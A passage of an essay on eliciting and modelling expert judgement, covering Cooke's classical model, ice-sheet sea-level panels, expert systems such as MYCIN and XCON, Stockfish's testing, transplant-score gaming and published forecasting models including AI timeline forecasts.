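In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts discuss the question but do not have to agree. Each expert first investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. The experts then compare answers and discuss the evidence with a facilitator, who also checks whether anyone has understood the question differently. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst aggregates these with a formula. Because the experts give estimates before and after the discussion, researchers can measure its effect.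 Hanea and colleagues report that discussion usually improved the group's answer, and that experts tended to keep their first estimate unless they heard a good reason to change it.

The fourth protocol, the classical model, comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts answer privately and do not have to agree. Some questions test them on their own field, and the analyst knows the answers to these or soon will. The analyst weights each expert's other answers according to their scores on the test questions.

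Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol works best. In one 2020 test with only three experts, the group judgement produced using SHELF was better than any expert's first estimate.

### How Cooke's model scores an expert

For each question, an expert states three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true answer. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty correctly, over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

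Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures how far her results are from those shares with this formula:

2N·I(s,p) = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

N is the number of test questions, the pᵢ are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and the sᵢ are the shares she got. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The analyst compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to get a p-value, the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would get a result at least this far off by chance. Cooke uses the p-value as the calibration score, so higher is better.

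Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. For the first expert, the four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers.

2 × 10 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) ≈ 0.89, which gives a p-value of about 0.83

For the second, they are 3, 2, 2 and 3.

2 × 10 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) ≈ 15.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.002

The first expert has the best possible score for ten questions. A perfect match is impossible because it would need half an answer in each outer interval. The second expert's ranges missed six of the ten answers when they should have missed about one, so he is badly overconfident.

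An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. If all ten answers fell inside them, five on each side of the median, the calibration score would still be 0.55. Cooke therefore adds a second score, called information, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with an even spread over all the values the panel considered possible. Suppose those values run from 0 to 100. One expert gives 30, 50 and 70, and another gives 40, 50 and 60.

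First expert: 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.2) ≈ 0.55

Second expert: 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.1) ≈ 1.15

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If these ranges are typical of the two experts, the first has a weight of 0.83 × 0.55, or about 0.46, and the second has a weight of 0.002 × 1.15, or about 0.002. The second expert is about twice as informative, but his low calibration score leaves him with almost no weight. Cooke intended calibration to dominate and information to separate mainly experts who are about equally well calibrated.

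An expert whose score falls below a cut-off gets zero weight. Cooke shows that with some cut-off, experts get the highest weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not determine where the cut-off should be. Analysts often try each possible level and keep the one that gives the combined panel the best score.

Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Averaging the stated values is easier but can produce a range that every expert thinks very unlikely. If one expert expects the firm to file in 4 to 6 months and another in 14 to 16, averaging the endpoints gives 9 to 11 months. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging the values gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 panels.

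### Whether the weights help on new questions

The 33 panels were professional studies carried out between 2006 and 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts before relying on them.

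Performance weights gave a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 32 of the 33 panels, but the same test questions were used to set the weights and to judge them. A fair test needs new questions, and organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they convened the panel to address. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the test questions, scored the panel on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Their combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times when the weights were set and judged on the same questions.

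On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted panels gave narrower ranges, which made them about twice as informative as the equally weighted panels, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss of calibration small, since individual experts' scores often differ by factors of thousands. Someone building a sea wall mainly needs the true value to fall inside the range, so they could still reasonably prefer equal weights.

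Earlier tests were less favourable. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, set the weights from the others and scored the panel on the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the test to 40.

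Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, so the panel's combined probability should be 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the panel gives tails a probability of only 32%. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the probability of heads to 32%, because the weights always shift towards the expert who was more wrong about the missing toss.

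Some of the disagreement comes from software. Cooke found that many of Lin and Cheng's figures did not match the published ones for the same studies, and that another team's program chose the cut-off incorrectly. Colson and Cooke used a program whose author had corrected some errors and then checked it against the standard software. Cooke has a stake in the result, but he and his colleagues have published the data, so others can repeat the test.

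Colson and Cooke looked for features of a panel that predict when the weights will help, and found no clear effect from the number of experts or the number of test questions. The weights helped most when the best expert was well calibrated, presumably because there was then a good expert to give more weight to.

*Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement* (Hartley, 2020) tested a different method on more than twenty of these studies. The method groups experts who answer alike and corrects for the overconfidence they showed on the test questions. Its results were better calibrated than those from performance weights but less informative. The choice between methods therefore depends partly on whether the user prefers a narrower range or one more likely to contain the true value.

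### Ice sheets and sea level

Melting ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty about future sea level. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used Cooke's model to estimate their effect from expert judgement, because computer models of ice sheets are limited and satellites had observed them for only about 25 years.

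Of the 31 active researchers invited, 22 took part in two-day workshops in early 2018, 13 in Washington and 9 near London. They considered three processes: snow building up, meltwater running off, and ice flowing into the sea. For each process, they gave 5%, 50% and 95% values for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, under warming of either 2°C or 5°C by 2100. This made 72 ranges, in addition to 16 test questions about glaciology.

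The organisers also asked how the processes depend on one another. For example, if ice flows from Greenland into the sea faster than an expert's 95% value, how likely is it that runoff also exceeds its 95% value? The probability is 5% if the two are unrelated, but it could be much higher if the same warming drives both, which would make extreme totals more likely.

The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered privately, which took six to eight hours. On the second day they saw provisional results and could revise their answers, but few did. Bamber and colleagues later excluded two people who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. Calibration scores among the rest differed by a factor of millions. The cut-off that gave the panel its best score would have given weight to only two experts, so the organisers chose a cut-off of 0.01, which kept eight and barely changed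 the panel's score.

The table gives the results for 2100, in centimetres above the level in 2000. The totals also include separate projections for the other causes, such as the expansion of warming seawater.

| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 90% range | Total rise, median | Total rise, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 | 3 to 81 | 69 | 36 to 126 |
| 5°C | 51 | 7 to 178 | 111 | 62 to 238 |

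Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should consider a sea-level rise of more than two metres this century, more than twice the upper value that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave in 2013.

In *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) reanalysed the experts' answers for 5°C of warming. When they treated the processes as unrelated, the ice sheets had a 1% chance of adding more than two metres to sea level by 2100. When they included the dependence the experts had described, the chance was 4.8%. The choice of weights affected the upper end of the range by a similar amount. Without dependence, performance weights lowered the 95th percentile from 173 to 148 centimetres, and including dependence raised it to 165.

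The reanalysis also shows how much the result depends on a few people. Two of the eight experts have more than half the weight, but one expects the ice sheets to add 79 centimetres on average and the other 43. Both did well on the test questions, so their scores are little help in choosing between them.

In its next assessment, in 2021, the IPCC was more cautious. For very high emissions it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, compared with the panel's equivalent range of 79 to 174 for 5°C of warming. It used the panel's figures only in a separate, low-confidence projection, though it agreed that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. Nobody can yet say which projection will prove closer, because the earliest date the experts considered was 2050.

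Good scores on the test questions may not carry over to such forecasts. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that the conditions for good elicitation are hard to meet when nobody has observed the event and the processes behind it are poorly understood. Bamber and colleagues had also run a smaller panel in 2012, and when Colson and Cooke tested it on held-back questions, equal weights did slightly better than performance weights.

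Three values also leave the analyst a lot to fill in. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* fitted different curves to experts' assessments of Antarctica and found that the choice of curve considerably affected the projections, above all at the extremes, which designers of sea defences most need to know.

### Asking experts what belongs in the model

The ice-sheet experts supplied numbers for a model whose main parts the organisers had already chosen. In most risk analysis, one analyst or a small team chooses the model's parts and how they connect. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021) argues that this choice is open to the same biases as any other judgement, yet few people use a structured process to make it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, British modellers left out agency staff who worked in several care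 homes and could carry the virus from one home to another. One modeller later said that others could have told them about this if they had asked.

Analysts given the same data may build different models. In the 1990s, thirteen research groups used the same information about fallout, soil, water and diet to estimate separately how much radioactive caesium people had in their bodies after the Chernobyl accident. One group's predictions for a site in Bohemia were close for 1987 and nearly perfect for 1989. Another group predicted too much caesium in 1987 because it overestimated how much contaminated food people ate, and too little in 1989 because it wrongly assumed that farmers would plough the soil. The upper end of its 1989 predictions looked right only because two errors cancelled out.

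Experts are usually asked to show the structure of a model by drawing a diagram, in which each factor is a box and an arrow shows that one factor affects another. Jane Cawson and colleagues organised an Australian workshop on forest fires where each group of experts listed the factors that drive fires and then drew a diagram. One group built its diagram around moisture and another around the microclimate of the forest. The organisers combined 13 diagrams by counting how often each factor and arrow appeared, but they thought it was more useful to compare the diagrams. The differences showed where people understood fire differently, often because they had worked with different data.

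Experts who draw a model freely can miss connections between factors. An analyst can instead ask them about every pair, but 20 factors make 190 pairs, and people find the task tiring.

A method by Ann Nicholson and colleagues applies the steps of Delphi to the whole model. Participants draw their diagrams separately and anonymously, discuss them with a facilitator, and agree on the factors and arrows. They then supply the probability of each outcome given its causes, which turns the diagram into a Bayesian network, a model that a computer can run. For the drug forecast, a panel working this way might notice that a larger company could buy the firm before it files, a possibility that might never come up if the panel were only asked how long filing would take.

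*Eliciting Model Structures* does not recommend a best method, because there are too few well-documented cases. Turning a diagram into equations remains difficult. An arrow from drought to fire does not show whether twice the drought means twice the fires, so someone still has to decide how the two are related.

### What a panel costs

The ice-sheet workshops took 44 days of specialists' time, not counting travel, preparation or the organisers' work. Even so, the experts had only five or six minutes per range, because they had to complete 72 ranges and 16 test questions in at most eight hours. The questions about dependence reduced that time further. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable. They know of no study that has measured whether answers get worse beyond that.

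Facilitators add to the cost. In Cooke's model the facilitator mainly needs to understand the scoring, but in SHELF and IDEA they must also manage an argument among specialists. Hanea and colleagues found no research on how much the choice of facilitator affects the result. They also found little evidence that training experts for these protocols improves their answers, although a short course in probability helped the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project.

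Good test questions are hard to write. They should come from the same field as the real questions, use the same format and require the same kind of thinking, and the panel must not know the answers. The analyst usually needs help writing them from a specialist, who then cannot join the panel. If a panel answers 20 questions in a day and ten of them are tests, only half the day is left for the real questions.

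Critics also dispute what the test questions measure. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes an exchange between Cooke and two psychologists, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who argue that test questions mostly reward skill at describing one's own uncertainty. Someone who knows little but admits it can outscore an expert whose best guesses are closer to the truth but whose ranges are too narrow. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward this skill, and that there is no reason to think it fails to carry over to the real questions. Colson and Cooke's results give him some support, since performance on some test questions predicted performance on others that were held back. But those were also test questions, so it is still a matter of opinion whether the skill carries over from measured facts about glaciers to predictions about the year 2300.

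The experts' answers to test questions are the only evidence most clients will have about a panel's quality. Without them, the organisers can say how carefully they ran the workshop, but not whether the experts' ranges tend to contain the true value.

### Results that outsiders can check and reasons they cannot correct

Outsiders can audit a panel's result if the organisers publish the experts' answers. After Bamber's 2012 panel, Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal combined the answers in a different way, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) analysed their method further in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. Both sides could argue about the calculation because they had the numbers, but neither could tell from them why an expert had given 80 centimetres and not 40.

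Even the organisers had to guess at some of the experts' reasons. In the 2018 panel, the experts' uncertainty about Greenland had grown since 2012, and Bamber and colleagues write that it is "difficult to determine the basis for this". They had asked the experts to rank the most important processes and explain their thinking, and they published a further paper, *Ice sheet and climate processes driving the uncertainty in projections*. These explanations are useful background, but nobody can rerun them to reproduce the experts' ranges.

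This makes the panel's forecast hard to update when the evidence changes. Bamber and colleagues think the high estimates for Antarctica partly reflect a theory, then new, that tall cliffs of ice could collapse one after another. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues reported simulations in which Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable in West Antarctica, did not retreat in this way this century. A critic who accepts their result can't take cliff collapse out of the panel's forecast, because the experts gave one range for all the ice flowing into the sea and no separate number for the cliffs. She would have to convene another panel, whereas the critic of the drug forecast had to change only one number.

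Discussion, as in SHELF and IDEA, reveals more of the experts' reasons, and Hanea and colleagues consider written reasons very important for decision makers. But the experts still turn those reasons into numbers in their heads, as do people on forecasting platforms, whether or not they post a comment with their probability. For others to be able to correct the reasoning, the organisers would have to ask for its parts. Each expert could give the chance that the cliffs collapse, a range if they do and another if they don't. This would introduce the errors that individuals make when they decompose a question, and it would triple the number of answers for every process treated this way. The ice-sheet experts were already giving 72 ranges in a day, so the organisers could do this for only a few of the most important reasons.

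## Rule-based systems in working use

Expert systems record the reasons behind experts' judgements, which a panel's estimated ranges leave out. Each reason is a separate rule, so a critic can change one without consulting the experts again. The best-known systems gave good answers, but people found the rules slow to write and expensive to keep up to date.

### One rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford University program, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the cause. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the project's book, gives an example of its rules. If an organism from the patient's blood is rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), and entered the body through the gut, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that it is a bacteroides,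 a type of gut bacterium.

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from the code that applied them. To find out whether an organism was a bacteroides, the code looked up the rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions. If a condition was the conclusion of other rules, the code checked those first. If no rule could supply a fact, the program displayed a question on the doctor's screen.

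The 0.9 is a certainty factor, which is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the rule removes. If the doctor had put the chance of a bacteroides at 20%, this rule would raise it to 92%:

0.2 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92

When two rules support the same conclusion, the second removes part of the doubt left by the first. Rules with certainties of 0.4 and 0.3 give a combined certainty of 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58.

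In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders admit that their attempt to justify this arithmetic from probability theory was flawed. Enough weak rules will make any conclusion look nearly certain. Thirteen rules worth 0.3 each give 0.99, even if all thirteen rest on much the same evidence. The factors also combined the likelihood of an infection with the danger of missing it, so nobody could check their calibration the way they could check a forecaster's. However, the experts needed only four or five levels of strength, and the advice changed little whether a rule had 0.7 or 0.8. Dawes found much the same with the weights in his formulas.

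### Getting the rules from the experts

*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that MYCIN's builders found it "totally useless" to ask their medical experts for everything they knew. They had more success discussing specific difficult cases and asking the experts to justify each question or decision. Each justification could become a rule, which the experts could then read and criticise. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who wrote much of the early program, kept a working version to show the experts what their rules led to.

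The person who does this work is called a knowledge engineer. For MYCIN, it settled into a cycle:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes them.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether the change has spoiled any.
4. If it has, they discuss the problem and go back to the first step.
5. The expert tries new cases until something goes wrong.
6. They stop once the program has handled a substantial number of new cases without trouble, and otherwise start again.

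This cycle partly addresses Dreyfus's worry that experts will recite the rules they learned as beginners. If an expert states a rule she no longer follows, the program will eventually give advice that she rejects.

### MYCIN against the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers gave the same written case summaries to MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a senior trainee in infectious diseases, a hospital resident and a medical student, and collected a prescription from each. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists rated them all without knowing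 who had written each one or that any came from a computer.

| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where a treatable cause went untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
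| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. It tied with the treatment the patients had received on the number of cases in which most raters were satisfied. This is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists, but weak evidence that it beat them. The doctors who had treated the patients achieved their clean record partly by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

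The raters disagreed a good deal among themselves. In one of the three cases that MYCIN "failed", it recommended penicillin, and so did four of the eight raters. The other four wanted a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. If Yu and colleagues had compared MYCIN with a single expert's answers, its score would have depended heavily on which expert they picked.

Yu and colleagues give the small sample of ten cases as the study's main limitation, but add that tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence. The study also used written summaries, for which a doctor had already examined each patient and recorded what seemed relevant. It therefore tested how well the rules combined cues that people had already noticed.

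### Why no ward used it

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter in the project's book, attributes this mainly to practical problems. Most doctors were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, this could take 30 minutes or an hour.

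Two of the main medical experts were also leaving Stanford, and the builders wanted to work on newer designs, so they stopped developing MYCIN in 1978. Within five years its rules were badly out of date, because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a much later workshop report, adds legal concerns to the reasons. Yu and colleagues had listed legal implications among the unanswered questions, but the builders gave far more weight in their own account to the time a consultation took.

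The same group designed its next system, ONCOCIN, to fit the daily routine of a cancer clinic, which began using it in 1981. Doctors there already filled in a paper form at each visit, and ONCOCIN put the form on a screen. Entering the data took five to seven minutes, and doctors could use the system on their own after half an hour's training. The rules were also easier to collect, because the clinic's chemotherapy plans were already written down and the experts mainly had to add what to do in unusual situations.

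### What XCON cost to keep

The Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose their computer's parts from a very large range. Some orders left out essential parts or included incompatible ones, so technical editors had to check each order, and orders piled up. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed a rule-based program, later called XCON, to check the orders and work out where each part should go in the cabinets. In the 1980s, Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year, presumably by Digital's own estimate.

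In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit describes the upkeep from inside Digital. The university delivered about 750 rules in 1980. Digital formed a group to maintain them, mostly engineers with little experience of AI, and none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university to take over, by which time there were about 1,000 rules. The total later reached 2,500. Digital set up a 14-week course for future maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

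*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules and about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) gives Digital's estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and calls upkeep the most serious drawback of the rules.

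Much of this work was needed because Digital kept bringing out new products that required new rules, not because the original experts had made mistakes. The company could justify the expense because XCON handled orders every day. A forecaster who runs a model twice a year spreads the upkeep over far fewer answers, which is a good reason to keep the model small.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

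Researchers call the difficulty of getting expertise into a program the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Experts are busy and not used to analysing their own reasoning, and the engineer who questions them knows much less about the subject and may not know what to ask.

The rules also affect one another. MYCIN's builders had expected that an expert could add a rule without reading the others. In practice, some experts wanted to see similar rules before deciding whether a new one deserved 0.6 or 0.8, and they sometimes needed to understand how the program would use it. When the builders counted how often each rule applied, they found that some never did. A few of those covered rare cases and were worth keeping, but others contained errors, such as a wrongly copied condition. The builders later wrote that they had underestimated the intellectual effort involved and how much an expert needed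 to know about the whole system.

Language models that infer an expert's steps from her work, as GPT-4o did with the maths tutors, may speed up the first draft of the rules. But XCON's maintainers spent years changing the rules after the first draft, and someone would still have to check such changes.

### Storing each correction as an exception

The Australian computer scientist Paul Compton developed a different way of adding rules after helping to maintain GARVAN-ES1, a system that wrote comments on thyroid blood tests for a Sydney laboratory in the 1980s. The experts accepted 96% of its comments when it went into use. Raising that to 99.7% took several years and roughly doubled the size of the rules. Each time an expert corrected a comment, the engineers had to fit the correction into the existing rules without breaking the system's handling of cases it already got right.

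Compton noticed that experts justified their verdicts rather than explaining how they had reached them, and that the justification depended on what they were comparing the case with. A doctor who rejects a diagnosis of an underactive thyroid will give one reason to a colleague who suspects a pituitary problem and another to one who thinks the patient is healthy. In 1990 he and Bob Jansen argued that a system should store each justification together with the comparison that prompted it. The resulting method is called ripple-down rules.

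Suppose a system contains the rule "if thyroid-stimulating hormone is high, report an underactive thyroid", which an expert wrote when she saw patient A. Patient B also has a high level, so the system gives the same report. The expert disagrees, because patient B is already taking thyroid tablets and the result suggests the dose is too low. The system shows her the two patients' records side by side and lists the differences. She picks "taking thyroid tablets", and the system stores this as an exception with its own conclusion, leaving the first rule unchanged. Later patients with a high level get the original report unless the exception applies, and the exception can have exceptions of its own.

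Patient A's report cannot change, because the expert had to choose a feature that patient A lacks. But the report could change for another past patient who was also taking tablets and whose record the system did not keep for comparison, even if the original report was right.

At St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney in the 1990s, pathologists used this method to build a system of about 2,000 rules while it was in daily use, without a knowledge engineer. At around three minutes a rule, the whole set would have taken them about 100 hours. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) examined several years of usage logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells the method. Experts were still adding rules years after a system went into use, and they could add them very quickly however large or old the system was, whereas XCON had become harder to change as it grew.

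One drawback is that an exception applies only beneath the rule it corrects, so an expert may have to enter the same knowledge in several places. Another is that a correction records the expert's judgement, not what later happened to the patient. The 99.7% for GARVAN-ES1 likewise measures agreement with experts. If the drug forecaster corrected her model this way, its forecasts would increasingly match hers, including where she is wrong, as would those of a formula fitted to her past forecasts.

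### Stockfish and thousands of test games

Every chess game has a result, so chess programs don't have to rely on an expert's opinion. Stockfish is an open-source chess program that Marco Costalba started in 2008 from an earlier program by Tord Romstad. It searches through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. For its first twelve years, it calculated the score with a formula written by hand. The formula added up points for the pieces, then adjusted the total for things like an exposed king, a pawn with a clear run to the end of the board or a rook on an open file. A strong player could read the formula and object to any of its terms.

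In 2013 Gary Linscott set up Fishtest, a system that lets volunteers lend their computers to test proposed changes. The new version plays the old one, and the developers accept a change only if the results pass a statistical test. They need a great many games because most improvements are tiny. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player who is 2 points stronger can expect this share of the points from a match:

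1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−2/400)) ≈ 50.3%

If half the games are draws, it takes about 60,000 games before an advantage this small is twice the typical chance error. Stockfish gained about 120 Elo points in the first year of Fishtest, enough to score about 67% against the version from the start of that year. The developers also tested simplifications, and deleted a term from the formula if the program played no worse without it. XCON's maintainers had no equally easy way to find out which of its 6,200 rules they could remove.

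Stockfish's development is the clearest practical support for Popper's claim that other people can improve a theory once it is stated. Strangers proposed changes to an explicit model for years and made it much better. But they could settle arguments by testing changes instead of debating them, and many changes that sounded sensible failed the test. A forecaster with 200 resolved forecasts could not detect improvements as small as those Stockfish's developers accumulated.

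In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to score positions, using a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. They trained it on millions of positions that Stockfish had scored by searching ahead with the hand-written formula. Stockfish 12, released the following month, won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. The developers kept the formula for some positions at first, then dropped it completely from the version released in February 2024.

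A network that people cannot read beat a formula that they had spent years improving. The formula was still useful, since the first networks learned from its scores. Fishtest continued as before, because volunteers can test a network by playing games with it even though they can't criticise how it reaches its scores. Where results are plentiful, testing can replace much of the criticism that a readable model allows. People who forecast events decades away have few results to test against, so they lose more by giving up a model they can read.

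### Gaming a transplant score

Chess positions don't change to suit the formula, but people do. Since December 2006, Germany has given priority for liver transplants largely by the MELD score, which estimates how soon a patient will die without one. The score at the time was a published formula based on three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

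Bilirubin and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) show how badly the liver is failing, and creatinine shows how badly the kidneys are failing. Dialysis lowers creatinine artificially, so the rules set it to 4 for any patient who has had dialysis twice in the past week. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 has a MELD score of about 15. If a doctor falsely reports two dialysis sessions in the past week, the score rises to 28.

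In 2012 investigators reported that doctors at Göttingen's university hospital had manipulated patients' data to move them up the list. Auditors later found serious violations at three other centres, including Leipzig, where staff had falsely reported that 37 patients were on dialysis. A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon in 2015, partly because parliament did not make false reporting of this kind a crime until 2013, after he had done it.

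Doctors could also exaggerate a patient's condition to a committee that had no formula, but with the formula they knew which false statement would help and by how much. The formula also made the fraud easier to prove, because auditors could compare each reported dialysis with the hospital's records. A forecaster's private model gives nobody a reason to cheat, but if all investors used a published rule that gave points for announcing a filing date, drug firms would probably start to announce dates they could not meet.

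### Doctors who had become used to assistance

A good system may also weaken its users' judgement. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors used it for some patients but not others.

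Doctors working unaided found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the aid was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so part of the drop may come from differences between the two groups. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

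The Polish system was a learned network rather than a written model, so the study is only indirect evidence about rules and formulas. The network searched the picture on the doctor's behalf, and the doctor may have become used to waiting for it to mark something. A nurse who works out an Apgar score still has to look at the baby and take its pulse, so she keeps practising that part of the skill. She may get less practice at combining the signs, because the score does that for her.

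## Published forecasting models under outside criticism

People who publish a model of events years away can't test every change the way Stockfish's developers could, so they depend much more on the open criticism Popper described. A few published models have now received such criticism.

### A benefit that never faded

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, publishes the spreadsheets behind its estimates of how much good a donation does. Its estimate for deworming relies heavily on a trial in Kenya, in which people treated for more years as children earned and spent more as adults. In the spreadsheet, this gain stayed constant over a working life of about 40 years. In 2022 Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, another charity research group, pointed out that the gain seemed to shrink from one follow-up survey to the next. They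 calculated that a continuing decline would cut the total benefit by about 60%.

GiveWell agreed that it should have allowed for decay, but estimated that this reduced cost-effectiveness by only 10% to 30%. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the rate of decay. Suppose, for example, that treatment adds $100 to a person's income in the first year of work.

No decay: 100 × 40 = 4,000

Decay of 2% a year: 100 × (1 − 0.98^40) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 2,770, or 31% less

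Decay of 5% a year: 100 × (1 − 0.95^40) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 1,740, or 56% less

The two groups agreed on the fault but disagreed about its size, and further surveys in Kenya can help settle that disagreement. GiveWell paid the critics $20,000 and opened a contest for other criticisms of its work. Nobody knows yet whether the new estimate is more accurate, because the people in the trial still have decades of work ahead of them.

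### Forecasting AI from the size of the brain

Forecasts of when AI will match or overtake people have also faced outside criticism, and have changed much more. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report known as "biological anchors". She used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, allowing for more efficient algorithms. Her median was 2050, meaning she thought such an AI was as likely to arrive before that year as after it.

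Tom Davidson, another researcher, built on her method and got a date of about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that his model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer figures. Other people could update his forecast without asking him.

### How the AI 2027 model worked

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI learns to do AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. An accompanying forecasting model, built mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much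 faster and more cheaply.

The first of its two methods extended a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds how long a task can be before an AI's success rate drops below a given level. This length is the AI's time horizon. At 80% reliability, the best AI in early 2025 had a horizon of about 15 minutes, and the forecasters thought it was doubling every 4.5 months.

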